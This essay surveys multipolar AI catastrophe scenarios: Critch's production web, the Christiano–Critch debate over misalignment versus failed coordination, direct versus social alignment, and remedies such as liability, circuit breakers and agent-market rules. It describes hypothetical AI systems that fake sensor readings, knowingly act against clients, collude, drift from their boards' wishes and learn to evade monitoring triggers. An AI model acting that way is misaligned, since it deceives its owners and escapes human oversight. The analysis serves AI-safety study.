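*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates Critch's central idea with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because no one has a fixed role. Whoever is in front chooses the route, and people may swap places. Someone who wanted to keep one friend from reaching the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to stop that friend alone.

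Critch thinks competition to increase production works in the same way. In the production web stories, it makes no difference whether companies automate managers or engineers first. Slow companies lose business to faster ones, and this feedback keeps the economy moving in the same direction. Anyone who understands the feedback can predict that automation will spread, even if they don't know which company will start it. Critch doesn't regard such a process as an agent, and he thinks some are good, such as competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

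Critch then describes one catastrophe in two ways. The first description focuses on agents: many companies and AI systems together destroyed humanity, and none of them was mainly responsible. The second focuses on the process, in which pressure to produce gradually took control away from people and then drove them extinct. Both descriptions can be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a human body, but they suggest different remedies. One is to give every agent a strong preference for humans surviving and staying in control. The other is to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch calls both remedies "arguably necessary", though he accepts that nobody has worked out how much pressure is tolerable.

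One reader thought the stories assume too much efficiency. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object to a change that saves money. The process the stories describe is less robust if the penalty for going slowly is small.

### The dispute

Christiano asked why an aligned firm in the production web would act against its shareholders. It would automate, trade and invest as eagerly as any other firm, so competition could explain why the world fills up with factories, but not why the shareholders never benefit from them. If farmland and oxygen were running out, firms that served their owners should work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity. An honest automated chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano concluded that the machines in the scenario must be badly misaligned, and that the scenario is dangerous only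 to the extent that they are.

Critch answered with an account of how a board could gradually lose control. At first, the automated chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. Rivals that skip these checks move faster, so the board tells it to check less often. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes all the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may make one harder to reach.

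Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding a very high value up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 remains 1. The warning is fair for small errors that compound, but it applies less well to a company whose board can reverse earlier mistakes.

Christiano rejected the example. He considered a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a textbook case of misalignment. Another reader suggested that the disagreement depends on how much work the checks require. If a small team could do them in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the damage. If they took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, it was badly misaligned from the start.

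The two also disagreed about how much firms gain by ignoring human values. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. In the simplest model, where wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the loss is even smaller:

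1 − 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 31%

An owner who spends a little on people therefore loses very little influence. Critch was more worried that firms with simple goals, such as growth, would cooperate with one another more easily, and that other firms would then copy them. Christiano replied that the firms in the story compete for their own profit, so it is unclear why they would give up any of it to help one another.

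Shulman agreed with Christiano. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly told them that a race would kill everyone, including them, Shulman thought they would have both the motive and the means to stop it, though he allowed that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks. Critch disagreed strongly. His personal estimate was at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures keep loosening control over their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

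Christiano described every machine in his story about good reports as misaligned. The automated financial adviser predicts that the client will be angry about the Ponzi scheme later, but buys into it anyway. The auditing systems reassure or frighten people, depending on how the systems were trained, whereas an honest system would explain what was happening. The story contains no machine that tries to help people but fails because of what the others do.

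A bad outcome does not by itself show that any machine was misaligned, as Critch pointed out to another critic. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes the same point using negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. By that standard, Christiano's verdict on his own story is sound, because he can name decisions that the systems knew their operators would reject. The production web is harder to judge because Critch describes few individual decisions.

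Rohin Shah found the two stories very similar and thought that neither would seem very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Suppose that leaky objectives have a 40% chance of becoming widespread, and that coordination then has a 50% chance of failing. The catastrophe would then have a 20% chance, and halving either number would reduce it to 10%. The better target would be whichever failure is easier to reduce. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on intent alignment, but thought this mattered less than which problem interested them more.

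### Changing one cause at a time

A thought experiment can separate the two causes. In it, a system is faithful when it does what its owner would want if they fully understood the consequences, and people coordinate well when they can make and enforce agreements.

| | People coordinate well | People coordinate badly |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful systems | Honest mistakes, and harm to anyone left out of the agreements | Races that the participants regret, with honest warnings about them |
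| Leaky objectives | People repair the leaks they can see, but hidden ones may spread | Most of the published scenarios |

If the systems' objectives leave out something important but coordination is good, the result depends on whether anyone can detect the omission. In the coastal region, once somebody measured the town's ability to rebuild, the companies and the council could agree to include it in every system's target. But treaties and better sensors don't help once the systems can fake the readings, as Christiano's story about good reports shows.

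If AI systems are faithful but coordinate badly, the clearest danger is a war like Critch's flash war. A commenter imagined military AI systems that sincerely serve their governments but bargain poorly. The systems recommend automatic threats, persuade leaders in good faith that this is safe, and start a war too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over nuclear weapons to systems that forecast so badly. The commenter answered that leaders might trust the systems because they had done well at other tasks. The scenario is plausible, but it relies on incompetence as well as failed coordination.

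### Whether faithful agents would bargain their way out

In the earlier example of 100 firms, each firm ends up 4 worse off if all of them take the harmful action than if none do, so all would gain from a ban. Even a partial agreement can help. If 21 firms hold back, each of them loses 3.95 instead of 4. But each firm outside the agreement loses only 2.95, so every firm would prefer that others hold back instead.

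Faithful AI agents could make such a deal much easier to reach. They could work out the damage, negotiate with all 99 other firms in an afternoon, and report honestly to their owners. But they would not stop firms from breaking it. A firm that breaks a complete ban gains 0.95, and an agent faithful to its owner will break the ban if the owner wants that. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 1.90 to make cheating unprofitable.

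The coastal town could also make a deal with its insurer. Keeping human staff would cost the insurer $4 million a year, while replacing them costs the town $6 million. If the town paid the insurer $5 million to keep them, each side would be $1 million better off. But thousands of residents would first have to learn what they were losing and agree on who should pay. Their own AI agents could help with both. If only the insurer, the bank and the supplier negotiate, they may reach an agreement that benefits them at the town's expense, much like the price-fixing among sellers in the auction experiments.

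Faithful agents would therefore probably stop a race that was about to kill their owners, which is the case Shulman had in mind. They are less likely to stop slow harm to people who have no part in the negotiations, such as the harm to the coastal region.

### Direct and social alignment

Much of the dispute comes from using the word "aligned" for two properties. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

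They give two versions of a story about Mark, who builds a recommendation system that keeps users engaged on a social network but also increases political polarisation. In one version this dismays Mark, so the system fails even its operator. In the other, Mark finds out and changes nothing, so the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The software and its effects could be identical in both versions, so an engineer who examined only the software could not tell which failure had occurred.

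A socially aligned system can still have some externalities. One that creates a great deal of value but displaces some workers may still be worth using. Social alignment does require some idea of what society wants, and people disagree about that. Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no overall winner. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that systems respect only the rankings that nearly everyone accepts, such as those that favor saving lives, and leave other questions to politics. This standard covers much of what matters for collapse, because hardly anyone disputes that a town should have food and water.

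Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort delegation by the number of people and systems involved, from one person with one system to many people with many systems. They explain why solving only the first case might not be enough for long. Once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and rivals will try to build their own systems. The world then has many owners and many systems, even if researchers have studied only the first case.

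Critch and Krueger's optimistic view is that people will coordinate by ordinary means, as they did in the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which governments signed 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Their pessimistic view is that technology will outpace people, as it outpaced military leaders in the First World War. To illustrate this, they suggest that if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster, science and diplomacy might flourish, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They don't predict which view will prove right, but argue that people should prepare for the worse one. The Montreal Protocol's 14 years was quick for a treaty, but the coastal town in the earlier example had only about 13.5 years in total.

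Recent experiments partly support Critch's side. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated groups of agents with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Each agent had its own leaning but also tended to follow the majority, which could push the group into a stable position that its members would not have chosen alone. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents contributed greatly changed the result, though all were told to follow the same standards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that people may be unable to correct a group even when they can correct each of its members.

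These findings are only weak evidence that faithful systems would ruin their owners. In the conformity experiment, an agent counted as aligned if it stuck to its default opinion, which is very different from understanding and caring about what somebody wants.

### Matching remedies to causes

Making systems more faithful won't help if their owners are content with the harm. The table therefore shows whether each remedy would still work in that case and which premise it targets.

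| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Works if owners are content with the harm? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better objectives, limits on optimisation | Objectives leak | Only if rules require it | Lower scores on the measured task |
| Liability and taxes | Flawed systems stay in use; costs fall on others | Yes | Someone must measure and trace the harm |
| Diverse models | Errors combine | Mostly not | Some firms give up the most accurate model |
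| Slower or looser coupling | Errors combine; damage reaches collapse | Yes | Idle reserves and slower service |
| Rules for agent markets | Use, combination and failed correction | Partly | Less useful agents; powerful central bodies |

**Better objectives.** This remedy has the most direct experimental support, since automated researchers have already reduced ten known faults in small models, but that support covers only faults that somebody can test. A more ambitious idea is to reward a system for preserving people's ability to do other things later. An insurer's system would then be rewarded for leaving the town able to rebuild. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* accepts that such methods reduce side effects in controlled settings but considers them much harder to use in an open society. An insurer that was alone in adopting one would also pay more in claims.

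Critch expected companies to work hard on making their systems do what they want, so he thought additional researchers would be more useful working on cooperation. Christiano replied that customers may be quite happy with a misaligned system that appears to do a good job, so commercial pressure won't necessarily solve the problem. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that companies do respond to some failures, but in that case the company's own tests had revealed them.

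Lawmakers can also write rules that apply directly to AI systems. Korinek and Balwit argue that such rules would restrain unscrupulous operators and guide inexperienced ones. They can also be easier to enforce, because checking one lending algorithm for bias is simpler than checking the separate decisions of many loan officers. A rule that every insurer's system must account for how cancelled policies affect a town would deal with the externality without putting any one insurer at a disadvantage.

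**Liability and taxes.** Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to a ban when an activity does some good but companies do too much of it. The government can give the revenue to the people the activity harms. The best experimental evidence comes from the pricing study, where deducting expected damages brought prices almost down to the competitive level, but the researcher knew exactly how large the overcharge was.

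In the coastal region, the amount would be much harder to set. If a court blamed the insurer, the bank and the supplier equally for the town's $6 million loss, the insurer would owe $2 million. That is half of what it saves by withdrawing, so it would still withdraw. If the bank and the supplier left only because the insurer did, a tax on all the harm caused by the insurer's withdrawal would be $6 million, enough to change its decision. To calculate that tax, the government would need to know how the three companies affect one another. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, modelled on those that governments require before building a highway. These could identify at least some of the effects in advance.

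The case for using diverse models is weaker than it sounds. Diversity made collusion harder to sustain in pricing experiments, but it did little to reduce shared factual errors. It may also require a firm to use a less accurate model. Having more diverse owners would do more for the coastal region, even if they all used the same software.

Stock market circuit breakers are the best real example of slower or looser coupling, and a common reserve saved some groups in the fishery experiments. Reserves work even if nobody has found the faulty objective, so they are valuable against hidden leaks. But they cost money every year and appear wasteful until something goes wrong, so competitive firms tend to cut them. Critch notes that fixing problems in tightly connected systems often requires even more connections, which makes the systems harder to loosen later.

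*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes partly separating markets for AI agents from the rest of the economy, so that a crisis among agents is less likely to spread. Some risk would remain because the markets must stay connected to the wider economy to be useful. Complete separation would be safe, but the agents could not buy or sell anything that people need.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for regulating agent markets. The paper is mainly about the risk that many limited agents might together reach general intelligence before anyone notices, but most of its rules would apply to simpler agents too. Every agent would have a permanent digital identity tied to a legal owner. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Logs that nobody could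 alter would help investigators trace harm back through a chain of agents.

Agents would also pay for some externalities automatically. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates, for example, would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became dangerous. Their exact triggers would stay secret so that agents couldn't learn to stay just below them.

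Tomašev and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough and propose four layers of defense: market design, safer individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer independently stopped 80% of failures, 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, would get through all four. If all four missed the same failures, 20% would get through. Such overlap is a concern because the proposal uses AI systems as judges and overseers, which may make the same errors as the agents they supervise.

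They acknowledge that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. They also acknowledge that the rules need a central authority, which powerful people or the agents themselves might capture, and that many of the measures do not yet exist in working form. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise proposes governing the whole system, on the grounds that an organisation's structure can fail even if every agent in it is perfectly aligned.

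Even a working warning system might miss the coastal region's problem. The suggested warning signs include sudden jumps in trading between agents and one group seizing an unusual amount of computing power. An insurer that cancels a few hundred policies a year would produce neither sign. The designers would have to add a measure of the town's ability to rebuild, and residents would need some way to request that measure.
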